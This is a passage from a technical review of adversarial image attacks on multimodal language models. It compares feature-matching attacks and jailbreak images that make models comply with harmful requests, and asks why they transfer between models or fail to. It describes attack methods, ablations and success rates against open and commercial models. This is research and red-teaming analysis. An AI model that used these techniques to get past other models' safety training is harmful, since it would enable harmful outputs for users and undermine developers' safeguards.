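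O-Attack therefore matches the global feature at the last 15 layers of ViT-g/14 and the last four layers of each of two smaller CLIP encoders. It uses neither patch features nor optimal transport. The attack passes the feature from each of these layers through the encoder's own final projection, which makes it comparable with text. It can then pull the image's features towards those of the target image and its captions, and away from those of the original image's captions.

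Two further components of O-Attack are meant to prevent overfitting. Dropout randomly switches off some of the encoders' internal values at every step, so that the image can't depend on any one of them. A consensus objective computes a similarity score for each of three surrogates on each of ten random crops, then rewards a high average and penalises variance among the 30 scores.

Suppose an image scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.3 on the other two. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.08. An image that scores 0.5 on all three has the same average and no variance, so O-Attack prefers it. An appendix to the paper gives a mathematical reason for this preference. If a victim's score is some weighted average of the surrogates' scores, then

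$$\text{victim's score} \ \ge\ \mu - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$$

where μ is the plain average, σ is the square root of the variance, and κ measures how far the victim's weights depart from equal ones. A victim that resembles only the second and third surrogates has a κ of 0.5. For the uneven image, the bound is 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.28, or about 0.3, which is exactly what this victim would score. For the even image it is 0.5.

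The bound applies only if the victim behaves roughly like a mixture of the surrogates, and Nie and colleagues write that CKA similarity alone doesn't establish that it does. Like Theorem 1 in the IAU-FOA paper, the bound leaves most of what needs explaining to its assumption about the victim.

### How much the choice of layers contributes

O-Attack's average of 77.1% on ten frontier models, against 44.0% for FOA-Attack, shows that high transfer doesn't require optimal transport. Nie and colleagues also tested partial versions on six of the ten models:

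| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| Consensus only | 59.8% |
| Consensus and captions | 60.7% |
| Consensus, captions and late image layers | 71.2% |
| Consensus, late image layers and dropout | 64.2% |
| Full O-Attack | 81.4% |

The attack already has almost half of its 42-point lead over M-Attack when the last image layer is the only one it uses. Some of that probably comes from averaging over ten crops per step, which M-Attack doesn't do and which also helped M-Attack-V2.

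The rise in average success rate from 60.7% to 71.2% is the best evidence for the late layers. The gain ranged from zero on Qwen 3.5 to 18 points on GPT-5.4. The partial versions have whole-number success rates on every model, which suggests 100 images per model. If so, the margin of error on the average gain is between 5 and 13 points, depending on how much the models' failures overlap.

But this comparison is between one layer and many. Nie and colleagues didn't test the same number of layers from elsewhere in the encoder. Extra layers might help in the same way as extra surrogates, because an image that has to match the target in 15 layers can't depend as much on the quirks of any one layer.

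O-Attack selects layers by their similarity to the surrogate's own last layer, not to the victim's layers. For ViT-g/14 it uses 15 layers, although the comparison with the victims covered only five. The ablation therefore can't show whether layers more similar to the victim's are better to attack. InternVL-3.5 is open, so a researcher could attack one surrogate layer at a time and check whether success rises with that layer's CKA similarity to the victim.

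The effects of the other components are also hard to separate. Captions add 0.9 points when the attack uses only the last image layer, but 17.2 points when it also uses late layers and dropout. Dropout appears to add 10.2 points, but the figures for the full attack are the same as in the main test on 1,000 images, so they may not be strictly comparable with the others. Three other dropout schedules scored between 72.7% and 75.8%, only slightly better than no dropout.

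### How early is too early?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, also blame overfitting on the last layer, but they match features at several depths of a CLIP encoder. At each depth, they match the global feature and the average of the patch features. They average the patch features to avoid pairing them, since patch sizes and cropping vary between models. Averaging is essentially the uniform matching that optimal transport was supposed to improve on. The attack also moves the image features at each depth towards the target text's features at the corresponding depth.

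SGHA-Attack also changes the target. It generates several images from the target text, keeps the ones that fit the text best, and matches a weighted mixture of them. Its lead over older attacks therefore reflects both the extra depths and the extra targets. *DART* (2026) argues mainly that attacks overfit to a particular target image, and treats altered copies of an image as samples from a distribution. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2026), a study of images that jailbreak MLLMs, attributes poor transfer to reliance on a narrow set of layer features and on frequencies that carry little meaning.

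It is still unclear how far back through a model's layers an attack should go. Nie and colleagues argue that early layers would only add noise, because image and text features don't yet correspond there, but they didn't test this. PRAF-Attack uses features from earlier layers, and it did much worse without its method for selecting them. That suggests some earlier layers are useful, at least for an attack that matches images only with other images.

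### Fine detail in the features, coarse changes in the pixels

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared features in the differences between patches. Its attack, FRA-Attack, applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a combination of slow and fast waves. With two patch features, e₀ and e₁, the slow component is their sum and the fast one is 0.71 times their difference. The sum mostly repeats what the global feature already contains, so the attack discards the slowest components and matches the strongest of the rest by optimal transport.

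"High frequency" in FRA-Attack doesn't simply mean fine visual detail, because the transform treats the patches as a list. Encoders normally list patches row by row, so in ViT-B/16, which has 14 patches per row, the patch directly below another is 14 places later in the list. A picture that gets steadily brighter from top to bottom produces mostly low-frequency components, while one that gets brighter from left to right repeats its pattern in every row and produces higher-frequency ones.

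FRA-Attack also filters the gradient with respect to the pixels, but in the opposite direction, keeping broad changes and weakening fine ones. A component halfway up the frequency scale retains about 35% of its strength. Yuan and colleagues reason, based on an earlier analysis, that fine pixel patterns are more likely to suit only the surrogate. The most direct test would be to compute several encoders' gradients on the same photographs and see whether the gradients agree more at low frequencies.

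They tested the two components on 1,000 image pairs with three CLIP surrogates:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

FRA-Attack keeps FOA-Attack's global loss and its weighting of surrogates. Without its gradient filter, FRA-Attack should differ from FOA-Attack mainly in transporting frequency components instead of cluster centres. Its success rate is still 12 to 22 points higher, which looks like strong evidence that frequency components transfer better.

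But the full attack loses only 3 to 6 points when frequency matching is removed. Either the filter achieves nearly the same gain by itself, or the two partial versions share some other advantage over FOA-Attack. A version with neither component would distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include one. On Gemini the attack did slightly better without the filter, though the difference is within sampling error.

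Yuan and colleagues call the filter "model-agnostic" because its formula uses no information about the surrogate, but what passes through the filter can still be specific to the surrogate. With ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, FRA-Attack's success rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14% on the three commercial models. If the filter removed most of what is specific to a surrogate, a single encoder should have done much better, unless ViT-B/16 lacks features that the commercial models use.

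Momentum, which carries part of the direction from previous steps into the next one, is a more ordinary component than either frequency treatment, but it had a larger effect. Without it, average success fell from 60% to 38%. All the attacks in the main comparison used momentum, so it doesn't explain FRA-Attack's lead, but the drop shows how much transfer depends on steady gradients, whichever features the attack matches.

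### Encoders with different training

If encoders with very different training respond to the same feature, that feature is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) base MPCAttack on this idea in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. It combines CLIP and DINOv2 with the image encoder of InternVL3-1B, which was trained as part of an MLLM. The attack concatenates the three encoders' feature vectors, then moves the joint vector towards the target's and away from the original's.

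In MPCAttack's formulas, the three encoders always have equal weight, although the paper says that optimising the joint vector lets them work together and adaptively balances their importance. The formulas scale each encoder's part of the joint vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two joint vectors is the average of the three separate similarities. The loss depends only on such averages. An image that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 therefore gets the same joint score as one that scores 0.5 on all three encoders. O-Attack's variance penalty would give the second image the better score.

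On four commercial models, MPCAttack averaged 63.4%, compared with 47.7% for FOA-Attack. FOA-Attack used only CLIP surrogates in this test, so the gap reflects differences in both the encoders and the objective. MPCAttack led by 16 points on InternVL3-8B, which shares a family with one of its surrogates, and by 20 points on GLM-4.1V, which belongs to another family. The gain therefore doesn't depend only on having a smaller model from the victim's family among the surrogates.

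MPCAttack also beat FOA-Attack in the IAU-FOA comparison, where both used the same surrogates, so its objective must matter as well. M-Attack-V2 improved greatly on two GPT models after its developers added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, which is better evidence for using surrogates with varied training. O-Attack gained less than 1 point from a fourth CLIP encoder. This fits the idea that variety matters more than number, but O-Attack already succeeded 81% of the time and had less room to improve. Adding two more CLIP encoders to M-Attack-V2 would be a fairer test.

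Removing CLIP from MPCAttack reduced success more than removing either of the other two kinds of surrogate. Li and colleagues attribute CLIP's importance to a close match between its features and those of MLLM encoders, which they infer from the attack's success. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2, which also learned from images and text, reduced transfer too, so image-text training isn't enough to make an encoder as good a surrogate as CLIP.

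### Removing the surrogate's own bias

The opposite strategy is to identify and remove the surrogate's quirks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* introduces DeBias-Attack, an untargeted attack on image-text retrieval that changes both the image and one word of the caption. To find the quirks, the researchers computed adversarial changes to images with almost no content, namely random noise and the average of all the images in a dataset. These images contain no recognizable object to disguise, so the changes should mostly reflect how the surrogate responds to pixels in general.

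The researchers computed these content-free changes on a CLIP transformer, the surrogate, and added them to ordinary photographs. The changes lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than changes computed on the photographs themselves did, but they transferred better to CLIP's convolutional version. Similarly, for the content-free changes, the surrogate's gradient agreed more with the convolutional CLIP's gradient than with ALBEF's or TCL's.

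This bias seems to be common to a family of models, not just one surrogate, so it could help an attack transfer between them even though it has little to do with the content of the image. Unlike CKA, the gradient comparison also reflects how models respond to small changes in the pixels.

DeBias-Attack removes most of the part of the gradient that points in the same direction as the bias. With g for the attack's gradient and r for a reference gradient that represents the bias, the corrected direction is:

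$$d = g-\beta\,\frac{\max(\langle g,r\rangle,0)}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

If g is (3, 1) and r is (1, 0), a correction strength β of 0.9 gives (0.3, 1), which keeps the second component and a tenth of the first. The attack then adds this result to a second, uncorrected gradient before taking a step, so the correction weakens the bias in the final update but doesn't remove it.

With ALBEF as the surrogate, the paper reports these success rates for finding the right caption:

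| Correction strength β | TCL | CLIP transformer | CLIP convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| 0.8 | 91.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

This is the best-controlled comparison in these studies because only the strength of the correction changes. A strength of 0.9 raises success by 12 to 13 points on the two CLIP models, which are unrelated to ALBEF, and lowers it by about 1 point on TCL, which is closely related. This fits the idea that the correction removes something only related models share, although the drop on TCL is small enough to be chance.

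The sharp peak is harder to explain. Going from 0.9 to 1.0 removes only the last tenth of the component, yet it lowers success by 4 to 6 points on the CLIP models. Perhaps the component also contains something useful, or the best value is partly due to chance.

The researchers also tried five kinds of reference image, combining the average image, a uniform grey and different amounts of noise. On the CLIP transformer, all five did 9 to 13 points better than no correction. None of the five was an ordinary photograph. Testing an unrelated photograph as the reference would show whether the lack of content matters or whether subtracting almost any second gradient would help.

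The paper reports two success rates for DeBias-Attack from ALBEF to TCL, a related model: 97.7% in the main results and 91.9% in the ablations, apparently at the same settings. GLEAM, an older attack, reached 96.3%, so it is unclear which attack is better in this direction. From TCL to ALBEF, DeBias-Attack scored 93.4% and GLEAM 98.2%. The correction clearly helps only when the models are unrelated.

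### The regions that models use

Shared features might also depend on which part of the picture a model uses. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) mapped how important each patch is to a model, then compared the top 20% of patches in different maps. Their overlap score is the number of patches in both top groups divided by the number in either. Two random selections of 20% would score about 0.11. They also used a rank correlation, which covers all the patches.

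| Maps compared | Overlap | Top patches in common, roughly | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 27% | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | 17% | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 20% | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 20% | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and caption-based map | 0.164 | 28% | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and caption-based map | 0.223 | 36% | 0.325 |

The encoders' most important image regions overlap little. The result for LLaVA and CLIP-L is the most surprising, because LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP-L model. The patches that matter most when LLaVA writes an answer overlap with CLIP-L's most important patches no more than random patches would.

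The caption-based map comes from Grad-ECLIP, which uses CLIP to find the patches that contribute most to the match between an image and its caption. This map agrees better with LLaVA, though still only moderately. When Zhang and colleagues hid parts of the images from an MLLM, hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP selected removed more of the original keywords from the captions than hiding the same number of random patches. The selected patches therefore matter for captions, but the experiment didn't test whether they matter for transfer.

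The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP-L is near random, yet Mei and colleagues' attack on a CLIP encoder of this type almost completely destroyed LLaVA's captions. This is a problem for the idea that attacks transfer because models use the same regions. If the importance maps are accurate, an attack can succeed without the two models using the same regions, at least when the victim contains the surrogate. But the maps may be a poor guide to what the models use.

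Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack concentrates its changes on the image regions that Grad-ECLIP selects. It succeeded 41.2% of the time against InternVL3, compared with 31.6% for VT-Attack, an older attack on visual features. Against GPT-5.4, when both attacks used three surrogates and varied inputs, the rates were 81.7% and 63.7%.

However, the two attacks have different pixel limits. Zhang and colleagues set an average limit of 8/255 and let the important regions exceed it. If the map covered a fifth of the picture evenly, each colour value there could change by about 34/255, while the rest of the picture could change by less than 2/255. Their attack also uses a different objective, with separate terms for the caption, the whole image and individual phrases. So the lead may come from the choice of regions, the larger changes within them, or the objective.

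### Did anyone identify the shared features before the attack?

Across the studies, matching one feature vector in one surrogate to one version of the target leads to overfitting, and varying the crops, layers, targets or encoders helps. The evidence for this is good, but it reveals little about what the transferable features are. Averaging over many conditions weakens features specific to any one of them. The remaining features could represent the concept of a dog, or they could be patterns that many encoders respond to but no person would notice, which researchers call non-robust features.

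Several of the papers nevertheless call the shared features "semantic", meaning that they represent the content of the image. The victim models' answers partly fit this description. In one example, Nie and colleagues altered an image of an ostrich to match one of people riding an elephant. Every answer they print mentions the elephant and its riders, while details of the river and trees vary. In another example, a photograph of a motorboat was altered to match one of sheep, and many models described sheep inside a red truck or trailer. Several answers also mentioned the boat's "Yamaha" label, so the attack had added the target's subject without fully removing the original's.

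Every successful targeted attack must have changed whatever determines how the victim model describes the image. Calling that "shared semantic features" does not explain the transfer unless someone can identify those features without knowing whether the attack succeeded.

The explanations for FRA-Attack and MPCAttack rest mainly on success rates. O-Attack and Grounding-Driven Attack start from independent measurements, but their experiments don't vary the measured property alone. DeBias-Attack comes closest to doing this, because it estimates a bias from images without content and then varies how much of it to remove. But it doesn't identify which features help an attack transfer, only a bias to avoid.

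Researchers could use open models to test directly whether shared features help an attack transfer. They could first measure, on ordinary photographs, which of a surrogate's features best predict the victim's. They could then run an attack on the most shared features and again on the least shared, with the same number of features, crops and steps and the same pixel limit. If the first attack transferred much better, shared features would explain at least part of transfer, and researchers could look for them before running an attack.

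## Why do some image attacks fail to transfer even between related models?

Feature-matching attacks change what a picture appears to show, whereas an image jailbreak is meant to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Feature matching needs only a vision encoder, but attackers usually compute a jailbreak image through the whole model, changing the pixels until compliant answers become likely. In most studies, these images work very well on the attacked model but hardly at all on others, even those with the same encoder and language model. If similar features explained transfer, jailbreaks should transfer between models this closely related.

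### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) is the largest study. It tested more than 40 open MLLMs, mostly from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in their encoder, language model or training. Each jailbreak image was universal, meaning it had to work with many different harmful requests. The images began as random noise or a photograph, and each pixel could take any value, so they weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. Claude 3 Opus rated how much harmful help the answers gave.

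The team attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its target in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None had more than a slight effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. Three further images, each computed on eight models together, worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one.

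Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four models that had started with the same encoder, language model and projector weights. They attacked the model trained on the least data. The resulting image raised the rating on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the attacked model. They also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on later versions of that model. The effect faded with further training, and after three passes the rating was about 40%, compared with 30% with no attack.

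A small difference in training could also prevent transfer entirely. Some developers train the projector alone and then together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training). An image computed on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model, although both models had started out identical. Images computed on eight closely related models at once transferred nearly completely to a ninth, except when the ninth was the two-stage model.

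Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The two-stage result suggests that the projector matters, because the extra stage in effect gives it a different starting point. The other explanation is that images can vary in too many ways. A text attack of 20 tokens has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ options, while their images had about 10 to the power of two million, so it is easy to find an image that works only on the surrogate.

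An attacker's freedom to change the image can't fully explain these failures. Even with a pixel limit of 16/255, a feature-matching attack can set each of 150,528 colour values to any of about 33 levels. That allows more than 10^200,000 possible images, yet many of these attacks transfer. The attacker's objective or search method must matter too.

Some earlier reports of transfer may reflect lenient scoring. Niu and colleagues (2024) reported image jailbreaks that transferred to several open models, but they counted as a success any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of those models a published example without the image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

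### Two models that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, an ICLR 2026 paper, offers an explanation that covers classifiers, language models and MLLMs. It distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its features, and argues that jailbreak images behave like the latter. The argument begins with a model that computes a feature vector φ(x) from an input x and then a single output:

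$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

The vector w determines how the model's features φ(x) affect its output. For a jailbreak, we can think of the output as the model's tendency to comply. A second model has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses Qᵀw in place of w, where Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects vectors. The two uses of Q cancel, so both models give the same output for every input.

Suppose w is (1, 0), the first model's features for an image are (3, 1), and Q rotates vectors 90 degrees clockwise. The second model's features are then (1, −3) and its readout vector is (0, −1), so both models output 3.

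If an attacker changes the picture so that the first model's features become (5, 1), the second model's become (1, −5), and both outputs rise to 5, so the attack transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds (2, 0) directly to each model's features, only the first model's output rises to 5. The second model's features become (3, −3), and its output stays at 3.

In general, adding a vector δ to the features changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For a fixed length of δ, the most effective attack on the first model points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is:

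$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

The transfer ratio R is the cosine similarity between w and its rotation by Q, so R is −1 if Q reverses w. Q can scramble every other direction without changing R, so an attack can transfer between models whose features differ overall, as long as the direction it uses is aligned in both.

For a random Q, the rotated w is equally likely to point in any direction, and in a high-dimensional space nearly all directions are almost at right angles to w. The average size of R is 0.64 in two dimensions, about 0.08 in 100 and about 0.012 in 4,096, a common feature length for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that length, an attack that raised the first model's output by 10 would typically change the second's by about 0.12, and half the time the change would be a decrease. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction,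 is less than three in a billion.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends mainly on the assumption that Q is random. Real models also differ by more than a rotation, and their features aren't read out with a single vector. The result shows that two models can behave identically and still not share attacks on their features, but whether this is true of two particular models has to be measured.

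### Tests on classifiers and language models

The ICLR team first tested ten image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet18. A change to the input pixels computed on one classifier worked almost as well on the others. But a change to the features at an inner layer had almost no effect when added at the same layer of another classifier.

For language models, the team computed soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker feeds to the model in place of the vectors for real words. Each attack used 80 vectors. The team tested eight models in three groups, and the models within each group had feature vectors of the same length. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another. However, the attack was unstable and often failed even on the model it was computed for, so not every trial was informative about transfer.

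Soft prompts did transfer between close relatives. The team retrained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 related models including the original. Many attacks worked as well on a relative as on the model they came from. The team also compared the models' features on 100 ordinary texts:

| Models compared | Paired cosine similarity | CKA |
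|---|---|---|
| Retrained relatives | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independent models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some pairs of independent models have a CKA as high as related pairs do, yet soft prompts don't transfer between them. The theory predicts this, because rotating a model's features leaves CKA at 1 but changes the directions that an attack on the features depends on. Paired cosine is more relevant than CKA for soft prompts, although it was a poor guide to pixel attacks in the earlier example of a rotated model.

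The high CKA scores may exaggerate how alike the independent models are. The team's formula omits the usual first step of subtracting the average feature vector. If a model's feature vectors all share a large common part, every inner product is large and positive, and two unrelated models can score close to 1. The mathematical argument that high CKA isn't sufficient for transfer doesn't depend on these scores, but the measured example supports it less strongly than it appears to.

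The last of these tests used 16 MLLMs from the Prismatic suite. The team attacked eight pairs of models with GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a request, and then tried each string on the other 14 models. Every string transferred to at least some of them, so the models were not resistant to transferred attacks in general. But the test used no images, so it mostly shows that the MLLMs' underlying language models share weaknesses to text attacks.

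### What happens after the projector

According to the ICLR paper, image jailbreaks can fail to transfer because each MLLM has its own projector, so a change to the image acts on the language model like a change to its features. Without this explanation, the theory would seem to predict transfer, since the jailbreaks change pixels, which all models share as an input.

To test this, the team compared the features that the Prismatic models produced for 100 small photographs. After the projector, no two models had similar features by paired cosine, though CKA was high within some groups. In the last layer of the language model, the features were again very similar for models that shared a language backbone, the language model they were built from.

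The team then computed a jailbreak directly on the projector's output, using only the language model, and added it to the projector's output in other models, where it also worked. They conclude that the language models are similar enough to share attacks and that the projectors prevent image jailbreaks from transferring. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* also reports that aligning the models' feature spaces restores transfer, which supports this conclusion more directly.

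The similarity in the last layer is weaker evidence, because models built from the same language model could have similar last-layer features for any image. Comparing one model's features for a dog with another's for a lorry would show how much of the similarity depends on the image.

The argument also has a gap, because different features after the projector can't block a pixel attack by themselves. For the attack to fail on one of the systems, the two must also respond differently to the altered image. Suppose two MLLMs are identical except that one model's projector rotates its output and its language model undoes the rotation. Their features after the projector would look unrelated, but every pixel attack would transfer perfectly, as in the example with (5, 1).

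Training may allow models that share an image encoder to respond differently to the same features. Developers train a projector and language model to give sensible answers about ordinary images, which puts little constraint on how they respond to features that ordinary images never produce. In a simplified example, an encoder outputs two numbers. One rises when the picture shows a street market, and the other is close to zero for every ordinary photograph. Every working projector has to pass on the market number in a form its language model can use, but the other number might weaken refusals in one model and do nothing in another. An attack that raises the market number would therefore transfer between these models, but a jailbreak that relies on the other number would not.

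This conjecture would explain why image jailbreaks fail where text jailbreaks succeed. Text also passes through a model-specific component, since every language model has its own vectors for words. But a text attack can only combine existing tokens, most of which appeared in the model's training data, whereas an image can produce vectors unlike any from a real photograph.

### Changing one component at a time

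Experiments on retrained models show which component has to stay the same for a jailbreak to survive. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, the researchers computed ordinary jailbreak images on two sizes of Qwen2-VL, an open MLLM. They then retrained different parts of each model on safety examples and tried the same images again. The ranges cover four limits on the pixel change, from 16/255 to no limit:

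| Parts retrained | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–95% | 85–99% |
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% |
| Language model and projector | 24–47% | 43–65% |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

Retraining the projector along with the language model made little further difference, while retraining the encoder stopped every attack. This suggests that the projector is not the main obstacle to transfer. However, the safety dataset had only about 4,000 examples, so training on it may have changed the projector very little. The examples also included images, so retraining the encoder may have stopped the attacks by helping the model recognise and refuse suspicious pictures, rather than by creating a mismatch of features.

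The one-stage and two-stage Prismatic models had the same encoder and still shared no jailbreaks, so differences between encoders can't explain the Prismatic results. Together, the two studies suggest that a large enough change to either component can break an attack.

Image attacks can also fail to transfer between related models that have no projector. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them together with the text tokens. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) computed universal jailbreak images on the 7-billion-parameter version, but none worked on the 30-billion-parameter version. On a LLaVA model, the images succeeded on 8 of 80 requests (10%), compared with 7 (8.8%) without an attack.

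This looks like evidence that transfer can fail without a projector, but the larger Chameleon was hard to attack. It refused nearly everything, and text attacks succeeded on at most 6% of requests. Text attacks succeeded more often on LLaVA, on 8% to 41% of requests, depending on how many requests the researchers had used to compute the attack string.

Half of the Chameleon images failed even on Chameleon itself. Converting an image into tokens involves a rounding step that gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with one of two smooth approximations. With one of these, images computed for a single request succeeded 70% of the time while the approximation was in place, but never when the model used its normal tokenizer, so the failure of such images on other models is uninformative. Images made with the other approximation still succeeded 47.5% of the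 time with the normal tokenizer, and these also failed to transfer.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learns from text and another from images. If their projectors converged too, then under the projector account image jailbreaks might start to transfer. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue against a strong form of the hypothesis in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language features. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. But their result compares vision with language, not one MLLM with another. Two MLLMs could have the same mismatch, in which case they might share attacks.

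### Changing a description and forcing a behaviour

Like image jailbreaks, feature-matching attacks change pixels, and the altered images pass through a projector the attacker has never seen. Yet the best of them succeed on most attempts against current commercial models. There are two main ways to reconcile this with the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer.

One reason universal jailbreaks transfer less well than attacks that change a model's description of an image is that changing a description is easier. The attacker only has to make a dog look like a street market to the model, and any MLLM will describe a market. A universal jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, including for requests the attacker hasn't tried.

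Results from Wang and colleagues' Qwen models fit this in part. In a separate test, they retrained only the language model of the 7B version, this time on general examples. With the smallest pixel limit, the transferred image produced the intended opening words in only 4% of answers, but the model avoided refusing in 91%, compared with 45% when there was no attack. A loose change in behaviour seems to have survived when a precise one did not. (An ordinary image might also have reduced refusals somewhat, and the comparison doesn't include one.)

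Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks jailbroke every model they targeted, and jailbreaking eight at once took no extra effort, so the task was not difficult in the ordinary sense. But the attacks did not find a solution that also worked on other models. An easy goal doesn't guarantee such a solution either. AttackVLM matched its target almost perfectly in the surrogate but barely changed LLaVA's descriptions.

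The other way to reconcile these results is to look at which parts of the model each attack depends on. The encoder takes pixels as input, and a change in those pixels reaches the language model as a change in its features. Feature matching aims for encoder features that a real picture of a market would produce. Each victim's projector has already learned to translate such features, so the attacker doesn't need to know how it does so. A jailbreak computed through the whole model can instead depend on how one particular projector and language model respond to unusual features.

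This explanation accounts for more of the evidence, including the failures between models with the same encoder. If it is right, feature matching should also transfer between MLLMs that share an encoder but have different projectors, which is roughly what happened when researchers put interchangeable encoders into LLaVA. The two explanations are compatible. Changing the description may be the easier goal because ordinary pictures already produce the features it needs.

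None of these studies directly compares images made to change a model's description with images made to jailbreak it. The published attacks also differ in their pixel limits, surrogates and use of cropping. With the Prismatic models, a researcher could compute both kinds of image on the same surrogate, with the same pixel limit and crops, and test them on models that share its encoder but have a different projector.

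### Jailbreak images that partly transfer

Recent attacks suggest that whether a jailbreak image transfers depends on how the attacker searches for it, as well as on the goal. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier failures to transfer to overfitting. They computed one universal image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, while randomly moving, rotating and rescaling the image and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded answers with the right general meaning, whereas earlier attacks had required exact words.

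The attack adds some text to each request, so the fairest comparison is with the same text and no image. These are the success rates on one set of harmful requests:

| Victim | Text alone | Image without the constraints | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91% | 80% | 93% |

On LLaVA, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the average success rate rose from 4% with text alone to 46% with the full attack, so the image clearly transferred. Without the random changes and the smoothness penalty, the average fell to 13%, although the attack still succeeded 63% of the time on the surrogate.

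The projectors were the same in all these tests, so different projectors don't make transfer impossible. The pattern also resembles M-Attack, where random crops made feature matching transfer much better. Cui and colleagues noticed shapes resembling text in their constrained images, and they suggest that many models respond to such shapes because they have learned to read. If that is right, the successful jailbreaks moved closer to the content of ordinary images. But their evidence is how the images look, and they didn't test whether removing the shapes would stop the transfer.

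*FORCE* also attributes poor transfer to the search. It reports that an ordinary jailbreak image stopped working on LLaVA-1.5 after very small changes to the model's weights. When the image's features were mixed with those of an ordinary photograph, the attack survived 40% ordinary features in the 31st layer but less than 10% in the 11th. The paper infers that the attack relies on fragile, model-specific features in the early layers. This fits the finding that features differ between models after the projector and become similar later. But the model's answer is nearly determined by the 31st layer, so the attack might survive mixing there whether or not other models share those features.

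The same study reports more transfer for ordinary jailbreak images than Schaeffer and colleagues found. On LLaVA-1.6, the images succeeded for 35% of the requests in one benchmark, but the researchers allowed an average of 68 attempts per request. Cui and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of requests from the same benchmark without any attack, so repeated attempts could account for much of the apparent transfer.

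There is less evidence from commercial models. With Cui and colleagues' image, GPT-4.1-nano gave harmful answers to 39% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 42% and Claude 3 Haiku to 16%, compared with 26%, 28% and 6% without an attack. The percentages suggest about 50 requests per model, too few to establish any one of these differences, and the added text may have contributed. In autumn 2026, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) and *Dressed in Authority* (2026) still described weak transfer between models as a limitation of existing image jailbreaks.

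## What other than feature similarity could explain transfer?

Comparing two models' features does not account for how strongly the victim model reacts to small pixel changes or how the attacker searched for the adversarial change. Researchers developed the main alternative explanations between 2018 and 2021, mostly on small classifiers, and several teams have since tested parts of them on encoders trained with images and text.

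### Victim sensitivity and gradient alignment

A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and an untargeted attack tries to raise it. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest, and its length, or norm, gives the rate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from a standard approximation: a small change raises the victim's loss by the inner product of the change and the victim's gradient g_v. An attacker who knows only the surrogate's gradient g_s moves a distance ε in that direction, so the victim's loss rises by

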